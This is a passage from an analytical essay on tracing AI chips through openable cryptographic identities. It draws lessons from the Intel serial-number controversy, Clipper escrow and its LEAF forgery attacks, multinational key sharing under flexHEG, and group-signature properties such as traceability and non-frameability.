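The groups still extended the boycott and asked the Federal Trade Commission for a recall, as MC Press Online's *Out of Blue* recounts. They argued that the number would soon stop being optional if companies began to rely on it, and that other software could undo Intel's patch. Shortly before the chip went on sale, an Intel manager admitted to Computerworld New Zealand that malicious people could hack the software.

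The number also drew objections abroad. *Encryption and cryptosystems in electronic surveillance* (Leprévost, 1999), a study for the European Parliament's technology assessment panel, recommended asking the NSA and FBI what part they had played in creating the number. It also wanted Parliament to consider legal measures to keep such chips out of European computers. *The Wolf Has Come* (Cao, 1999), an article in the Chinese army's newspaper, reported that China's Ministry of Information Industry had told computer makers to disable the number. Government computers with the chip were not allowed to connect directly to the internet, even with the number turned off.

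Intel gave up on the processor serial number the following year. *Intel nixes ID tracking numbers in future 1.5 GHz Willamette chip* (McCullagh, 2000) reported in April that, according to an unnamed Intel source, the benefits of the planned security features did not outweigh the "bad rep" they would give the company. Intel confirmed the decision in May. *So farewell then, Intel PSN* (The Register, 2000) gave Intel's official position that pressure from privacy groups was not the reason, although a spokesman conceded "an element of negativity". Microsoft said that it had never used the number and knew of no software company that had. The protest clearly hurt Intel, but the company was also dropping a feature that few people wanted.

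The Intel case is a weaker objection to openable identity than it first appears. Intel's number did not reveal anyone's files, but websites could have used it to recognise a computer and combine what they knew about its owner. An openable identity would hide the number from them. Intel's number was also easy to fake, because, as Schneier (1999) pointed out in *Intel's Processor ID*, a website had to trust whatever number the user's software sent back. He thought this left users in the same position as Clipper had, because wrongdoers would get around the system while people who knew no better lost their privacy. A signature from the chip would prevent much of this faking.

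Schneier did see one good use for the serial number, tracing stolen processors. Pentium chips were so valuable that thieves hijacked lorries to get them, and sometimes killed the drivers. A database of stolen chips' serial numbers could have destroyed the market for them, but Intel had said it would not use the number for this. Tracing smuggled AI chips is much closer to that use than to the ones Intel advertised.

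The fear that an optional identifier would become compulsory still applies, and so does the Chinese ministry's refusal to trust an identifier that was supposedly off. From 2008, Intel built a technique called Enhanced Privacy ID into its hardware, which lets a chip prove that it is genuine without revealing which chip it is. By 2016 Intel had shipped more than 2.4 billion of these keys. A verifier can refuse to deal again with a chip that has misbehaved, but no authority can open a signature and identify the chip that made it. A government tracing smuggled chips would need that ability.

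## The case for keys held jointly by several countries

If one government alone could identify every AI chip, owners in other countries would have to trust that government, however good the cryptography was. Some people think this made Clipper hopeless outside the United States. They would let a government identify a chip only if several countries agreed, and would let all those countries inspect the design.

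Both of Clipper's escrow agents were American agencies. In *On solutions to the key escrow problem*, Hoyle and Mitchell wrote around 1997 that leaving control of all the keys in one country "could never be widely acceptable". Sharing the design with other governments wouldn't have helped, because Clipper depended on a secret cipher, and the Americans would have lost control of the keys once anyone else knew it. Hoyle and Mitchell did not oppose escrow itself, and they expected governments that couldn't have it to restrict encryption even more.

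### Escrow between countries in the 1990s

In 1995 Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, asked how escrow could work between countries that might not trust each other. They suggested only that it might need a hierarchy of keys and escrow agents that all the countries could accept. Hoyle and Mitchell later pointed out that a British warrant has no force in France, so each country needs an escrow agent that its own police can approach. They also noted that countries have different rules about who can get a warrant and when.

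Researchers at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, proposed an answer in a project with Vodafone, partly funded by the British government. In the scheme that Jefferies, Mitchell and Walker (1996), in *Practical solutions to key escrow and regulatory aspects*, describe, each country has "trusted third parties". These organisations supply customers with encryption keys and give keys to the police when they have a warrant. Suppose Alice in Britain wants to send a message to Bruno in France. With the small numbers used earlier (powers of 5, and remainders after division by 23), it works like this:

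1. The British and French third parties share a secret. Each puts the secret and Bruno's name into the same formula, and both get the same private key for him, say 9.
2. The French third party gives Bruno this key. The British one gives Alice his public key, the remainder of 5^9, which is 11.
3. The British third party also gives Alice a private key, say 3, and certifies her public key, the remainder of 5^3, which is 10.
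4. Alice raises 11 to the power of 3 and gets a remainder of 20. She encrypts the message with 20 and sends her public key along with it.
5. Bruno raises 10 to the power of 9, also gets 20, and decrypts the message.

British police can get Alice's 3 or Bruno's 9 from the British third party, and French police can get Bruno's 9 from the French third party. Either number is enough to calculate 20. Neither country has to ask the other for help or even tell it about the warrant.

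The protocol therefore ended one country's monopoly by giving two governments separate access to the same message, and neither needed the other's consent. Jefferies and colleagues also described a version that divided a user's keys among several third parties, but all had to be in the user's own jurisdiction. Draft requirements from the British trade ministry, which Hoyle and Mitchell reproduce, show why officials might have preferred this. The ministry wanted the police to have near-immediate access, without regular communication between third parties, whereas joint control would require countries to consult each other about every request.

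Chen, Gollmann and Mitchell came closer to joint control in *Key Escrow in Mutually Mistrusting Domains*. Their escrow system used several third parties that users and governments would trust "collectively but not individually".

The British government chose the simpler approach. In March 1996 the part of GCHQ responsible for protecting government information published a version for official email, in which government departments took the place of countries. Officials also promoted similar arrangements for the health service and tried to persuade other European countries to adopt the protocol. Anderson and Roe found eight problems with it in *The GCHQ Protocol and Its Problems* (1997).

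The most serious weakness for an international system was the secret that each pair of third parties shared. Anyone who stole it could read all the traffic between their customers, and a thief could steal it from whichever party guarded it less carefully. Anderson and Roe pointed out that even Clipper had divided its keys between two agents. GCHQ replied that it knew these secrets needed protection and that there were several ways to provide it. But the shared secret also let the third parties calculate the same keys without contacting each other, so dividing it would have made this less convenient.

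A stolen personal key was also hard to replace. Bruno's key was derived from his name, so his third party could issue him a different one only if he changed his name or the third parties changed their secret and reissued everyone's keys. Anderson and Roe thought adding a date to the formula might fix this.

Anderson and Roe's objection about administration was harder to answer. If professional bodies managed the keys, a doctor emailing a nurse in the same practice would have to contact the doctors' regulator, and the nurse would have to contact the nurses' regulator to read the message. GCHQ said the system would scale well because users dealt only with their own third party. Anderson and Roe answered that if each of Britain's 12,000 health providers ran its own third party, communication between the third parties would become the bottleneck. They also reported that a British official who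 chaired a European Union security group had admitted that "law enforcement" in this context meant national intelligence, a difference foreign governments had good reason to care about.

### The OECD's guidelines

The best opportunity for a common policy came at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries. According to *OECD tries to prevent privacy abuses on encryption policy* (1997), a newsletter article, the United States wanted the OECD to endorse escrow. On 27 March 1997, after a year of talks, the 29 member governments adopted guidelines that neither endorsed nor rejected escrow.

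The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning Guidelines for Cryptography Policy* (1997) says national policies "may allow lawful access" to encrypted data or its keys, but that this does not mean governments should, or should not, pass laws to allow it. Under the guidelines, countries could arrange access across borders by agreement, and governments should not obtain a key that only proves identity unless its holder consents. An openable identity could follow the rule on identity keys and the similar one from Abelson and colleagues.

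The guidelines did not lead to a common escrow scheme, and they gave governments little basis for one. In its press release, the OECD (1997) called them "a non-binding agreement", and they did not affect each country's sovereign rights. The OECD said they were broad because they reflected "the diversity of views among Member countries". Britain's plan to license trusted third parties also met opposition at home, where many civil-liberties groups backed Akdeniz's reply in *First Report on UK Encryption Policy* (1997). According to the OECD's *Conclusion of the Fifth Review of the 1997 Recommendation* (2024), member countries have reviewed the guidelines five times and never revised them.

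### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

In April 2025 James Petrie, Onni Aarne and two colleagues proposed shared control for AI chips, in a three-part report for ARIA, a British research funding agency. They call their system flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* describes a second processor, called the guarantee processor, inside each AI chip's tamper-proof enclosure. Everything entering or leaving the AI chip passes through it, so it could certify, for example, that training a model took fewer than a certain number of operations, without revealing the exact number. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, a separate circuit wipes the secret keys and can also ruin the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Nobody can trigger this circuit remotely.

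A rule might, for example, stop the chip from training a very large model until the model has passed a safety test. New rules arrive in firmware updates, which the guarantee processor accepts only if the right parties have signed them. Under shared control, each update would need signatures from a minimum number of states, called a quorum.

Clipper's designers kept Skipjack secret so that nobody could build it into a telephone without escrow. Frankel and Yung asked how users could check that a tamper-proof chip contained the right algorithms when some of them were classified. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose keeping only the keys secret and publishing their design so that outsiders could look for hidden surveillance or deliberate flaws. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled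 Guarantees*, add that keeping the protective measures secret would achieve little, because the main attackers would be the participating states, which would know how the system worked anyway.

If the design is published, a manufacturer could make AI chips without the guarantee processor, which is the danger that secrecy was meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie would rely on inspections of chip factories and a register of relevant chips to detect this. That is more realistic for AI chips than it would have been for encryption software, because few factories can make advanced chips. A country that can make them could still leave the system gradually, but the others would have time to react.

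Most of this does not exist yet. In April 2026 Ansari classed guarantee processors that measure computation as needing research and development, and cited an assessment that found no working prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. A guarantee processor would also be a single point of failure, and nobody has published how much it would slow the AI chip by handling all its traffic. Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They also estimated that chips with built-in flexHEG hardware would displace others in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started serious work. If that work had started in April 2025, this would have happened around the end of 2028 at the earliest. Modifying existing chips would be quicker but probably less secure.

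### Five states and one opening key

The flexHEG reports are mostly about sharing control over rules, but states could share the power to identify a chip in a similar way. For example, the United States, Britain, Japan, China and India could each hold one share of the key that decrypts serial numbers, and any three of them could use it together.

One method makes the key the height of a curve at *x* = 0. If the key is 7, the curve could be 7 + 2*x* + *x*². Five states each receive one of the curve's heights at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Any three states can work out the key because only one curve of this type passes through their three points. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two states can't determine the key because many such curves pass through their two points, with different heights at *x* = 0. Real systems choose the curve's other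 numbers at random and calculate with remainders, so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

The states never have to assemble the key. In threshold decryption, which Frankel and Yung describe, key holders decrypt a message using only their shares. To decrypt a chip's identity, each state would apply its share to the encrypted serial number, and the states would combine the results. They would also have to create the key jointly, or one computer would briefly hold all of it, as Clipper's workstation did. A single public key can serve every chip, so the states wouldn't need a separate share for each one. *Scalable Key-Escrow* (Damgård, 2003) describes a similar scheme, in which escrow servers divide one secret among themselves instead of storing a key for each user.

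If five states hold keys and three are needed for an opening, two states cannot block it, because the other three can go ahead. Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block a decision as the total minus the threshold, which would be two here, but blocking takes three.

Any three states can also collude. The United States, Britain and Japan could identify Chinese chips without telling China, while China and India together could neither stop them nor identify an American chip. A powerful country might also pressure two weaker ones into cooperating. Dividing the key among five countries therefore offers much less protection than it appears to if three of them usually act together.

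If China and India leave and refuse to use their shares, the other three can still open identities, but only if they all agree, so each gains a veto. China and India still have their old shares and need only one more to open identities themselves, perhaps from a disloyal official in London. The remaining states can prevent this by creating new shares of the same key on a different curve and destroying their old ones. If a third state leaves before they do, the three that left can together open any identity, and the two that stay lose that ability.

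| Shares needed to open | States needed to block | After two states leave with their shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Any two of the remaining three can open an identity |
| 3 | 3 | The remaining three must all agree |
| 4 | 2 | The remaining states cannot open an identity |
| 5 | 1 | The remaining states cannot open an identity |

A higher threshold makes collusion harder but blocking easier. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to demand a veto over rules about AI so that other states can't combine against them. A state with a veto over revealing identities could use it to protect its own smugglers, which would defeat the purpose of tracing chips.

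Deadlock over rules would matter more than deadlock over identities. If the five states disagree about opening an identity, one serial number stays hidden. But Aarne and Petrie propose that each set of rules expire after a period such as three months, and every chip could stop working if the states failed to agree on the next set. A state that had secretly bypassed the controls on its own chips could then refuse to sign and disable everyone else's. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a majority extend the old rules. But if only three states or blocs had a say, two could threaten to withhold the extension to extract concessions from the third.

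### Why states might refuse

The United States would lose some control by sharing the opening key. It now enforces its export restrictions without needing approval from Britain or India, but under the five-state arrangement it would need two other governments to agree before it could identify a suspect chip.

Aarne and Petrie offer a simple model of why rivals might cooperate anyway. Two rival powers have an agreement on how to develop AI, and each can keep to it or race for dominance. Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times as much as keeping the present balance of power, the first to break the agreement has a 75 per cent chance of winning, and racing brings a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe. If defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, breaking the agreement is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping it. The choice is almost even, and a slightly greater risk of catastrophe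 would favour cooperation.

The result depends on both sides fearing the same disaster. Aarne and Petrie accept that governments are unlikely to adopt anything like flexHEG unless they come to believe AI is as dangerous as nuclear technology. Smuggling creates no such shared fear, because a country whose companies use smuggled chips benefits when the chips stay hidden. The case for joint keys is therefore much stronger for a treaty on dangerous AI than for enforcing American export controls.

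### Whether the chip matches the design

Engineers from five countries could approve every line of a published design and still receive chips that differ from it. A factory might add a hidden circuit that leaks the signing key, or a flaw that only one government knows how to exploit.

Aarne and Petrie would have international inspectors watch the factories and a separate organisation test the guarantee processors. Customers would receive random selections of chips, so that a spy agency couldn't arrange to buy a particular batch. Inspectors would also take one finished device in a thousand for thorough testing, and would photograph at least some of the chips in great detail to compare them with the design.

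If someone slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, a one-in-a-thousand sample would have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one. For 100 altered devices the chance falls to about 10 per cent, and for 5,000 it rises above 99 per cent. Even when the sample includes an altered device, the tests would have to recognise the alteration. Sampling is therefore a reasonable defence against a country that wants to hide a large cluster, but a poor one against a thief who needs only one altered device to steal a valuable AI model.

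Rival blocs that don't trust each other's factories could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device. The device would shut down if the two processors gave different outputs, so a hidden flaw in one would not be enough to compromise it. The blocs would still need an enclosure they both trusted, and Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. They think the duplication might raise the cost of the security hardware from, say, 5 to 10 per cent of the cost of the AI chip. Countries outside both blocs could rely on such a device as long as the blocs did not collude.

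## Can the identifying field be forged or removed?

Dividing the key that decrypts the identifying field among five countries achieves little if the serial number they recover belongs to the wrong chip or to no chip. Both were possible with Clipper. In 1994 Blaze showed that an owner could replace the identifying field, called the LEAF, with random digits that passed the validity check. In 1995 Yair Frankel and Moti Yung showed that an owner could send a LEAF from someone else's chip. Frankel and Yung's attack matters more for tracing AI chips, though Blaze's is much better known.

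### Forty-two minutes with a borrowed card

Blaze got his equipment from the NSA. After NSA staff briefed Bell Labs about Clipper, he and a colleague asked, half joking, whether they could post a summary online, and the agency agreed. A week after they posted it, the NSA invited Blaze to its headquarters and sent him home with a prototype Tessera card, the version of the chip for personal computers. Blaze recalled in 2011 that his hosts asked only that he play with it and perhaps find some interesting uses. They also agreed to let him publish his results.

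The card was much easier to study than a Clipper telephone because Blaze's own software could send data straight to the encryption chip. He wanted to know how hard it was to use the cipher without sending a valid LEAF. In *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994), he reported that the only obstacle to a false LEAF was the 16-bit checksum.

Blaze didn't need to know the checksum formula, because the card would test any LEAF he gave it. He could generate random 128-bit strings until one passed. Each string had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing and took 38 milliseconds to test, so the search took about 42 minutes on average. With 60 cards working at once, it would have taken less than 45 seconds. He looked for a faster method and found none. A well-known shortcut would have needed only about 256 tries, but it requires the attacker to see the checksums, which were encrypted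 with the family key.

Investigators who decrypted the outer layer of a forged LEAF would have found a random serial number and 80 random bits in place of the session key. Of the 4.3 billion possible serial numbers, only 17,000 belonged to chips whose keys were in escrow in March 1994, so about one forgery in 250,000 would have matched such a chip.

Blaze built the forgery into a program that encrypted stored files. It worked just like the version that used genuine LEAFs, except that it spent 30 to 50 minutes in the background finding a forged LEAF for each file. An email program could have done the same if its users didn't mind the delay.

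A longer checksum would have stopped him. These are the average search times at the speed of Blaze's card:

| Length of checksum | Average number of tries | One card | 60 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits (final design) | 65,536 | 42 minutes | 42 seconds |
| 23 bits (April 1993 design) | 8.4 million | 3.7 days | 1.5 hours |
| 32 bits | 4.3 billion | 5 years | 1 month |
| 64 bits | 18 billion billion | 22 billion years | 370 million years |

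Even a 32-bit checksum would not have been entirely safe. Blaze expected that someone who connected directly to the chip, rather than through a card reader, could search several orders of magnitude faster. At a thousand times the speed, the 5-year search for a 32-bit checksum would take about two days. A 64-bit checksum would still take 22 million years at that speed.

### What the flaw did not do

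The flaw did not expose anyone's calls, and Blaze pointed out that it made users slightly safer, because a thief with stolen escrow keys could not use a forged LEAF to decrypt a call. Forging a LEAF was also impractical on the telephone, because a caller could not search for a matching one until the two telephones had agreed on a session key, and few people would wait 42 minutes for a connection.

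Markoff (1994), in *Flaw Discovered in Federal Plan for Wiretapping*, reported the flaw on the front page of the *New York Times* on 2 June. The NSA did not dispute it but said that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would probably choose a simpler method. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, said that people who wanted to work around Clipper could, but that the government was counting on most criminals not to bother. His example was Oliver North, a White House aide who was intelligent and careful about security but forgot about the backup tapes of his emails, which investigators later found.

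That may have been a reasonable bet for ordinary wiretaps, but it is a poor one for AI chips because a smuggler with millions of dollars' worth of processors can afford to hire an engineer to get around the safeguard.

NIST replied in two statements, which Ferguson (1994) forwarded to the Cypherpunks mailing list in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower*. It said the chip's designers had fully understood this kind of attack and accepted the risk. Industry had at first opposed any checksum, because a single error on a noisy line could make the receiving chip reject a genuine LEAF, but eventually accepted one provided the LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The designers had lengthened the serial number so that several manufacturers could make chips without reusing each other's numbers, and this left only 16 bits for the checksum.

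NIST also emphasised that the method was too slow for telephone calls, citing the 28 minutes given in Blaze's draft of May 1994 (the later paper gives 42). It said the NSA had already added safeguards to the production version of the card. An AT&T spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch (1994) that Clipper telephones did not have the weakness, because their users could not access the LEAF.

These replies are fair for telephones. But the standard also covered fax and computer data, and the government was developing the card for email, where a delay of 42 minutes might not matter. The weakness was also not hard to spot. Blaze credits Ken Shirriff with independently suggesting, in an internet newsgroup post on 27 January 1994, that people might be able to forge the checksum by guessing. NIST published the standard 13 days later with the 16-bit checksum unchanged.

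### Which faults a later version could fix

Blaze divided the system's properties into three overlapping categories. Implementation properties belong to the particular chips and software, which a manufacturer can replace. Architectural properties come from early design decisions, such as the length of the LEAF, which engineers can change only by rebuilding much of the system. Fundamental properties belong to any escrow system that does the same job, so removing them would make the system less useful. He said he had not looked for bugs in the prototype, and that the weaknesses he found were mostly architectural or fundamental.

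The LEAF's size limited the length of its checksum. Enlarging the LEAF to 192 bits would have left plenty of room for a longer one, but every chip, protocol and program that handled the field might have needed changes. A less disruptive repair was to leave 16 bits of the session key out of the LEAF and use the space to double the checksum to 32 bits. The police would then have had to find the missing bits by trying all 65,536 possibilities, which Blaze thought would take suitable hardware a few seconds at most.

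Other repairs would have harmed honest users. Making the card take two seconds to check a LEAF would have made forgery about 50 times slower, but it would also have delayed every legitimate connection. A chip could have shut itself down after too many invalid LEAFs, but Frankel and Yung noted that an enemy could then disable somebody's telephone by sending it many invalid ones, which would be dangerous for an ambulance service.

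Two people who cooperated could communicate without sending a LEAF, which was closer to a fundamental flaw. The sender left it out, and the recipient's chip generated its own LEAF and accepted that instead. The designers could have made chips reject LEAFs they had generated themselves, but that would have stopped people from encrypting a file and later decrypting it with the same card. A determined user could also have evaded the check by buying a second card to generate the LEAF.

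An openable identity is harder to remove than Clipper's identifying field, because the verifier wants a complete reply and can reject one without a sealed serial number. The owner can still stop a chip from replying at all, and improving the field won't prevent that.

### A genuine field from the wrong chip

Frankel and Yung experimented with two MYK-78T Clipper chips on a board built at GTE's laboratories. They gave both chips the same session key, as in an ordinary call. Chip A encrypted a message and produced a LEAF containing the chip's serial number. They then encrypted a different message on chip B and sent it with chip A's LEAF.

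Chip B would normally have produced its own LEAF when encrypting, so they set it to decrypt and loaded chip A's LEAF, which chip B accepted because it was genuine. In the cipher mode they used, the chip encrypted a message by XORing it with a stream of digits that depended on the session key and a starting value. XORing with zeros changes nothing, so when they had chip B decrypt a string of zeros, it output the stream itself. They could then XOR that stream with any message to encrypt it.

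Anyone who intercepted the result and removed the outer layer of the LEAF would have seen chip A's serial number. Frankel and Yung called this "squeezing" a LEAF.

Frankel and Yung imagined a criminal gang running a premium-rate telephone line for people who cared about their privacy. The gang would collect a LEAF and a session key from every caller and could later attach them to its own conversations. The police would see an innocent caller's serial number and ask the escrow agents for that caller's unit key, which would also decrypt the caller's other calls. A defendant could also use a LEAF to support a false alibi, as evidence of having been somewhere else. They wanted courts to know that a LEAF did not prove which chip had encrypted a message.

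The attack faced practical obstacles. The attacker needed a session key that the innocent person's chip had used, and equipment that gave access to both the key and the LEAF. AT&T said its telephones did not give this access. If the two ends of a call negotiated the session key together, the person receiving the false LEAF also had to be an accomplice. The experiment worked on real Clipper chips, so it is good evidence of a design fault, but it does not show that criminals could easily have done the same with the telephones on sale.

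Borrowing a LEAF was in one way less harmful to a wiretap than forging one. The borrowed LEAF contained the right session key, so the police could still decrypt the criminal's message once they had the innocent person's unit key. The LEAF would identify the wrong chip, but on a telephone call the police might recognise the speaker's voice.

A system for tracing AI chips reports only a chip's identity, so investigators have no voice to check it against, as they would in a Clipper wiretap. If a smuggled chip sends random digits, investigators cannot identify it, but they know something is wrong. If it sends the serial number of a chip in a university laboratory, they will think the system has worked and visit the university. The smuggler goes free, and an innocent owner may lose access to updates or face prosecution.

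A longer checksum would not have helped, because the borrowed LEAF was genuine. Frankel and Yung proposed that each chip calculate the session key from the identities of both sender and receiver, using a secret formula inside the tamper-resistant hardware. A LEAF taken from one pair of chips would then have been useless to another pair.

This would still not have stopped two criminals working together. They could derive a second key from their session key, generate genuine LEAFs for the second key, and send those while encrypting with the first. The police would find two valid LEAFs with the right serial numbers, but decrypting the conversation with the key they recovered would produce only noise. Frankel and Yung thought the chips could prevent this only by authenticating every message as well as its sender and receiver, which would take a great deal of extra processing.

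### A field that anybody can check

Only another Clipper chip could check a LEAF, because the check required the family key. The police discovered a forged LEAF only when they tried to use it. Eric Verheul's binding cryptography would let a network operator detect the forgery sooner, without knowing any secrets. Verheul and van Tilborg's 1997 paper *Binding ElGamal* compared the method to an airport metal detector.

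The sender uses the same random number to encrypt the recipient's and the recovery agent's copies of the session key. With the small numbers used earlier (powers of 5, and remainders after division by 23), suppose the recipient's public key is 11, the agent's is 8 and the session key is 18.

1. The sender picks a random number, 3, and sends the remainder of 5^3, which is 10. The recipient's copy of the session key is the remainder of 18 × 11^3, which is 15. The agent's copy is the remainder of 18 × 8^3, which is 16.
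2. An outsider divides the agent's copy by the recipient's. The answer is 21, because 15 × 21 leaves a remainder of 16. Dividing the agent's public key by the recipient's gives 7, because 11 × 7 leaves 8.
3. If both copies contain the same session key, it cancels out in the division, and 21 must be the remainder of 7^3. The outsider doesn't know the 3, so the sender has to prove that the power that turns 7 into 21 is the same one that turns 5 into 10.
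4. The sender picks another random number, 4, and publishes the remainders of 5^4 and 7^4, which are 4 and 9. A challenge number arrives, say 2, and the sender answers with 2 × 3 + 4 = 10.
5. The outsider checks that 5^10 leaves the same remainder as 10^2 × 4, which is 9, and that 7^10 leaves the same remainder as 21^2 × 9, which is 13.

Both checks succeed, and the outsider has learned neither the session key nor the 3. If the agent's copy had contained 12 instead of 18, the division in step 2 would have given 14, and the last calculation would have given 16 instead of 13. Cheating is easy with numbers this small, but the designers of a real system can make a successful cheat far less likely than Clipper's 1 in 65,536.

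The sender calculates the challenge by putting the encrypted message and the rest of the data into a fixed public formula whose output is unpredictable, so nobody needs to be present to issue it. The designers suggested also including the recipient's identity and the date. Including these inputs ties the proof to one message, so it will fail if somebody copies it onto another.

Verheul and van Tilborg also considered a "tempted policeman", who intercepts a company's confidential message and gets a criminal to send it again. The recovery agent, believing that the message came from the criminal, would decrypt it for the policeman. As in Frankel and Yung's experiment, the field was genuine but in the wrong place. They proposed requiring senders to encrypt another copy of the session key for themselves, so that the agent could check whose message it really was.

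Young and Yung (1998) pointed out in *Auto-Recoverable Auto-Certifiable Cryptosystems* that a sender could get around the method by encrypting a message with the recipient's public key before sending it through the system. The proof would be valid, but the police would recover only a message that was still encrypted. Pfitzmann and Waidner (1998) published a separate attack in *How to Break Fraud-Detectable Key Recovery*.

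The designers had already answered a similar objection in *Binding cryptography* (1996), an email exchange from that October. They said they were trying to build a system that did not help criminals, not to stop criminals from using other encryption. They added that criminals who encrypted twice would still need a way to exchange keys. This answer is weaker in Young and Yung's example, because the system's own public directory supplies the key.

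Young and Yung preferred to check users' keys before anyone used them. Each user would create a key pair and a certificate proving that the escrow authorities could recover the secret key. Anyone could check the certificate, and the directory would refuse to list a public key without one. Encrypting a message with a listed key before sending it would not hide it from the authorities, because they could recover the matching secret key. Young and Yung acknowledged that people could still use different encryption software.

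Double encryption is much less of a problem for identifying a chip than for reading a message. A message can contain anything, including another encrypted message, and no outsider can tell whether the contents are the real message. But a chip's serial number has to be on the register, and the chip can prove that it is. If the owner encrypted the number a second time, the proof would fail.

### What an AI chip's identity would need

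The field has to be bound to the report it comes with. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that ordinary attestation ties the description of the software to a particular piece of hardware. An openable identity has to keep that tie while hiding which hardware it is. A single signature should therefore cover the verifier's random number, the firmware description and the encrypted serial number. If anyone moved the encrypted number to another report, the signature would no longer match. The LEAF was tied to a session key and a starting value, but other people could have both.

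A verifier also has to be able to check the field without opening it. This requires a proof that the sealed number belongs to the chip that signed the report. Proving only that the number is on the register would not rule out the use of another registered chip's number.

Cryptographers call part of this requirement "traceability". In a group signature scheme, it means that opening any valid signature identifies some member of the group, according to *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026). *CACTI* (2020) lists the related property that members cannot evade traceability by working together. Clipper lacked traceability because Blaze's forged LEAFs passed inspection but identified nobody.

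Finally, nobody should be able to pin a report on a chip that did not make it. Cryptographers call this "non-frameability". *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* requires that even if every other member of the group conspires and the group manager's secrets leak, they cannot produce a signature that opens to the one honest member. Frankel and Yung achieved the equivalent of such a forgery with Clipper, using only two chips and a shared session key.

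The condition about the manager matters because a government might want to frame somebody. An opening authority could use a false report as a pretext for cutting off a foreign company's chip supply. To prevent this, each chip needs a signing secret that neither the authority nor the manufacturer has. A manufacturer that fuses keys into AI chips could keep copies and use them to forge signatures indistinguishable from those of its customers' chips.

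An authority could also open a genuine report and announce the wrong serial number. *Nicknames for Group Signatures* (2025) includes a formal test for a dishonest opener who tries to produce a proof that points to the wrong user. If the authority had to publish a proof of its result with every opening, the accused owner could check it. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures* (2018) adds a proof that a particular member did not sign something. This would let a suspected owner clear its name without the authority revealing whose chip was responsible.

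Checks that don't involve a hidden identity also need some of these properties. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) discusses methods that governments could introduce in about a year to verify a chip's location, user and use. Measuring a chip's location doesn't require a sealed serial number, but an inspector checking whether a particular exported chip is still in its authorised data centre needs to be sure they are measuring the right chip.

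### Evidence that a design has these properties

The designers should start by publishing precise definitions and a proof that their scheme meets them. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) already provides definitions for groups that keep gaining members, which suits a factory that makes new chips every day. It also includes a scheme with a proof of security.

These proofs usually show that a successful forger could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe is extremely hard. *Lattice-Based Group Signatures*, for example, shows that anyone who could frame an honest group member could also solve one of two such problems. A proof like this is strong evidence that a forger could neither guess a field nor borrow one. But it assumes that the numbers are long enough and that the chip follows its design exactly.

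The finished chips therefore need the kind of testing that Blaze gave the Tessera card. AT&T's spokesman told CyberWire Dispatch that the Clipper chip had never been tested that way.

A government proposing an openable identity could give outside researchers a batch of chips, the secrets of many other chips and a copy of a test system's opening key. It could offer a large reward for a report that passes inspection but opens to no registered chip, or for one that opens to a chip whose secret they were never given. One success would prove that the design or the chip had a fault. If good teams failed for a year or two, that would be decent evidence, though not proof, that both were sound. The tests would have to come before mass production, because a fault in the architecture would probably remain in every chip already sold.

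Laboratories would also have to try to physically extract a signing key from a chip. Anyone who succeeded could sign as that chip from anywhere, and cryptography would offer no protection because the signature would be valid. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that making AI chips tamper-proof still faces major technical challenges. Until that changes, an opened identity will show which key signed a report, but not necessarily which chip did. A court should therefore treat it as a reason to inspect the chip, not as proof against the owner.

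## Can the holders of the keys be trusted to guard them?

An unforgeable identity stays private only as long as the holders of the opening key don't misuse it and nobody steals a copy. Clipper's designers tried to prevent both misuse and theft by splitting each unit key between two agencies.

### Two agencies under one president

Splitting each key into two components worked well against a single wrongdoer. According to a government statement that Godwin (1994) shared online, knowing one component was no better than knowing neither.

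But the workstation that programmed a chip held its complete unit key, and so did the police decrypt processor once it had combined the two components. Kammer (1994) described the combining step to Congress on NIST's behalf in *May 4 House Hearing on Clipper, Raymond Kammer testimony*. A thief who got into either machine would not have needed to open a safe to get the key.

The owner of a Clipper chip couldn't change its key, even after the police had used it. In written answers to a Senate subcommittee in June 1994, NIST (1994) explained that owners who could change their keys might put in ones the government didn't have. NIST did not consider a chip compromised after the police had used its key, because the police had to stop decrypting when the wiretap ended. An owner who doubted that they would stop had to buy a new chip.

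Splitting a key is also much less useful if both holders can fail at once. Suppose each agency has a 1 in 100 chance of losing its components in a given year. If the two losses are unrelated, the chance of both is 1 in 10,000. If there is also a 1 in 200 chance that a single event, such as an order from above or a break-in at a shared contractor, exposes both sets, the overall risk rises to about 1 in 200, about fifty times as high.

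An obvious weakness of Clipper was that both escrow agents belonged to the executive branch. The president could dismiss the head of either one at will, and the Attorney General could change the rules for releasing keys without notice.

The guardians of the family key, which revealed chips' serial numbers, were even less independent. NIST told the senators that the Justice Department held one component and the FBI, which is part of the department, held the other. The complete key was also stored in every decrypt processor and at the programming facility, in a safe that two people had to open together. When the senators asked what a thief could do with the key, NIST answered that it would reveal only serial numbers, but those are what a system built to identify chips needs to keep secret.

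### Courts, companies and other custodians

*Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) points out that a commercial escrow agent is independent of both parties and liable for mistakes. Clipper's escrow agents worked for the same government as the police, and the procedures for releasing keys set no specific penalties for violations.

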